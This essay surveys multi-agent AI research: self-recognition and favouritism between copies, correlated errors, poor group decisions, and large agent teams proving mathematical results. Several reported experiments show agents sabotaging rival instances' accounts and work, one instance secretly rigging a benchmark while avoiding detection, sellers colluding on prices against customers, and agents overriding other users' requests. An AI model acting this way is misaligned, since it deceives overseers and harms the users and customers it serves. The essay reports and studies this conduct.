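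The largest difference is in loyalty. Ruth's aims are in her saved state, so every copy starts with them. An instance gets some general dispositions from its weights, but its immediate goal usually comes from its instructions. If two companies use the same model to negotiate with each other, each wants its instance to take its side. Instances of one model are like a clan in Hanson's sense because they have the same origin. They have a common aim only if their instructions give them one or training has made them care about something strongly enough to override conflicting instructions.

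### Recognising and favouring the same model

An instance that meets another agent online can't favour a copy of its own model unless it recognises the copy or someone identifies it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested recognition with summaries of news articles. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of humans and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. Models also tended to rate their own summaries higher than others did. When extra training changed how well models recognised their own work, their preference for it grew with that ability.

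Recognition was much worse in a later test. For *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai and colleagues asked ten models whether they had written a given text and which model had written it. Only four of the ten ever named themselves as the author, and accuracy was rarely better than chance. The models mostly guessed that a text came from the GPT or Claude families, regardless of the true source. The contrast suggests that recognition depends heavily on the task. A model that gives high marks to writing like its own may also just be responding to a familiar style, so the high marks don't show that it would give up anything for another instance.

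Long and Teplica came closer to testing that in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025). They had four models play a repeated public goods game, in which players choose how much to put into a common pot that grows and is then shared among everyone, including players who contribute nothing. The researchers told some players that they were playing with another AI agent and others that they were playing with themselves. What the models were told significantly changed how much they contributed, but contributions to the pot rose in some settings and fell in others, whereas a general loyalty to copies should have raised them consistently.

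Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the most dramatic conflict between instances. In each trial, three instances of one Claude model, initially unaware of one another, had four hours to translate the same program into three programming languages. The researchers ran 120 trials for each model.

Instances of every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Some disguised their own programs as a rival's. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials either ended with one instance locking the others out or didn't end at all. With the later Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, although in some of those an instance had first locked the others out and then let them back in.

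All three instances had the same weights in every trial, so shared weights don't prevent conflict. The difference between models shows that training can make truces much more common. But no trial mixed models, so the experiment can't show whether instances fight copies of themselves less than they fight instances of other models. It also doesn't show how an instance would treat a rival it knew to be its copy.

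Some truces resembled Hanson's contracts more than Shulman's shared aims. In several trials, instances of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a speed contest between the three programming languages. The instance assigned Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so. It won, and the others accepted the result, which settled the dispute peacefully but meant abandoning what their users had asked for.

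Researchers could test for loyalty by pairing an instance with a copy of itself in half the trials and with a different, equally capable model in the rest, and giving each pair conflicting goals. If the instance gave way more often to its copy, they could repeat the trials with false information about who the opponent was. An effect that depended on what the instance was told would suggest that the model favours opponents it believes are copies of itself. If the effect depended only on who the opponent really was, the cause might be that copies predict each other well.

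### Acting alike without a common aim

Instances of one model often behave very similarly. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them gave their first branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When the researchers asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to one another but still ran into similar failures.

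Similarity can make a group worse at getting what its members want. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which lowered their rewards. In another experiment, agents sharing a system that could run only a limited number of jobs flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

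In a different setting, the agents cooperated at the expense of their customers. Between three and eight agents sold identical goods bought at the same wholesale price, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They matched one another's prices to the penny even without the channel, by reading the public listings. Hanson expected a clan to use contracts to stop its members from undercutting one another, but these agents avoided undercutting without contracts.

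The pricing experiment is poor evidence of loyalty, because each seller profited from high prices whether or not it cared about the others. Competing human firms also fix prices. To measure how much the shared model contributed, the experimenters would have to replace some sellers with agents running a different model. If prices then fell, similarity would be part of the explanation, but if they didn't, any capable sellers might have kept prices high.

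Similarity also makes copies less useful for checking one another's work. Suppose five agents review a contract and each has a 10% chance of missing a forged signature. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it only once in 100,000 cases. If they always overlook the same forgeries, all five miss it in one case out of ten, as often as a single reviewer would.

### The same aim and poor teamwork

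Hanson's objection that people with identical values may still coordinate badly now has some experimental support. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse candidate, but each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and these together pointed to the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

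A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running the other models did so in only 17–36%, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts were misleading. The agents had no reason to hide anything, but they either failed to mention what only they knew or gave way once the others seemed to agree, as people often do in similar experiments.

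Agents working for different people do worse still. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks such as sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order. In all four environments, the group got worse results when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them.

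This fits Dai's prediction that one AI serving a single purpose would coordinate better than several with different purposes. But the single agent could also see every request and did not need to send messages, so its advantage may come from having more information rather than a single purpose. The remedies suggest that both matter. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped. With the food orders, Paliskara and colleagues fixed more failed orders by blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages than by having them try again.

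### Teams of a thousand and ten thousand

OpenAI has run one of the largest known teams of this kind. On 1 September 2026, it started groups of agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that some groups tried to prove that solutions to the equations of fluid flow always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they don't. Agents could communicate within their own group, and the group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents running at once.

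Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. About 88 hours after the start, the agents had proved that a smooth force can make a fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time. Another model took 17 more hours to write a version of the proof that a computer could check.

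This very capable team organised itself only in part. Humans decided which problem should get more agents and when to share ideas between groups. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. The agents sent about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they spent far more effort on their own work than on writing to one another. The other problems took a further 170 billion tokens. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that all 300 billion would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose costs are unknown.

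Anthropic's agents had more trouble staying organised. In a project Anthropic published in September 2026, dozens of them wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a human first proved in 1995. According to Anthropic, the agents in early attempts lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Agents could look up which pieces were ready to work on, and each piece had its own file so that they didn't overwrite one another's work.

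According to Anthropic's technical report, agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's and proved them, while humans wrote no mathematics beyond the theorem itself. The team finished in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code. The agents had been just as loyal in the failed attempts, but they had lacked a reliable record of who had done what.

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) and four colleagues repeated the task without Prove2Me. They ran 1,000 agents, each on its own virtual machine, with one as the lead and 999 as its helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Software reminded the lead 19 times how much time remained, but no researcher directed the work.

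The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. It used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. The comparison is uneven, because the researchers gave the larger team a newer model, a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 results that the earlier team had proved. Martin's team had also tried running 100 agents on one shared machine, but had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

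Mathematics suits such teams unusually well. The work divides into separate statements, and proof-checking software rejects faulty steps, which largely removes the danger that the copies will all overlook the same mistake.

Teams without such a checker have done less well. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Groups of 80 running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, respectively, but few reached the finished program because they often conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by each keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

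Identical agents, like identical twins, can also need an arbitrary way to decide who leads. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in Minecraft with instructions to build a thriving civilisation. Ada, the agent listed first in their directory, became the leader, and others asked for her approval. The agents wrote rules, permits and a record of food rations. But they had cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds, and they spent the run in crowded shelters with little food. They sent about 5,900 messages, or nearly 40 per agent per hour. By comparison, if 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes throughout, each sent only about three an hour.

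Few of these projects show how much the agents gained by working together, because nobody gave the same computing power to agents working alone. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large groups of agents will dramatically increase what AI can do. One of the better comparisons partly supports him. Anthropic asked 45 agents running Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, using a shared forum and peer review. The group found 266 flaws, while separate agents found 21 with about a quarter as many tokens. But the separate agents were told to look in the main parts of each project, and roughly half of the group's discoveries were outside those parts. Within them, both methods found about as many flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so each method found many that the other missed.

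Another comparison supports Hanson's preference for prices over shared values. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system in which 10 to 17 agents bid virtual money for the chance to work on the next step of a problem. Agents that help solve it earn money, and those that keep making useless contributions run out and may be removed. With practice, a group of specialised agents running Llama 3.1 improved from 15.9% to 57% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. A single agent using the same model scored 51.9%. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auctions.

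These agents ran the same model and worked on the same problems, so prices were useful mainly for finding which agent could help next. The gain over a single agent was only about five percentage points, and a group may use far more computing power than one agent. Zhenting Qi, one of the system's designers, plans to compare groups against a stronger model and against a single model that thinks for longer, with the same computing budget for all three.
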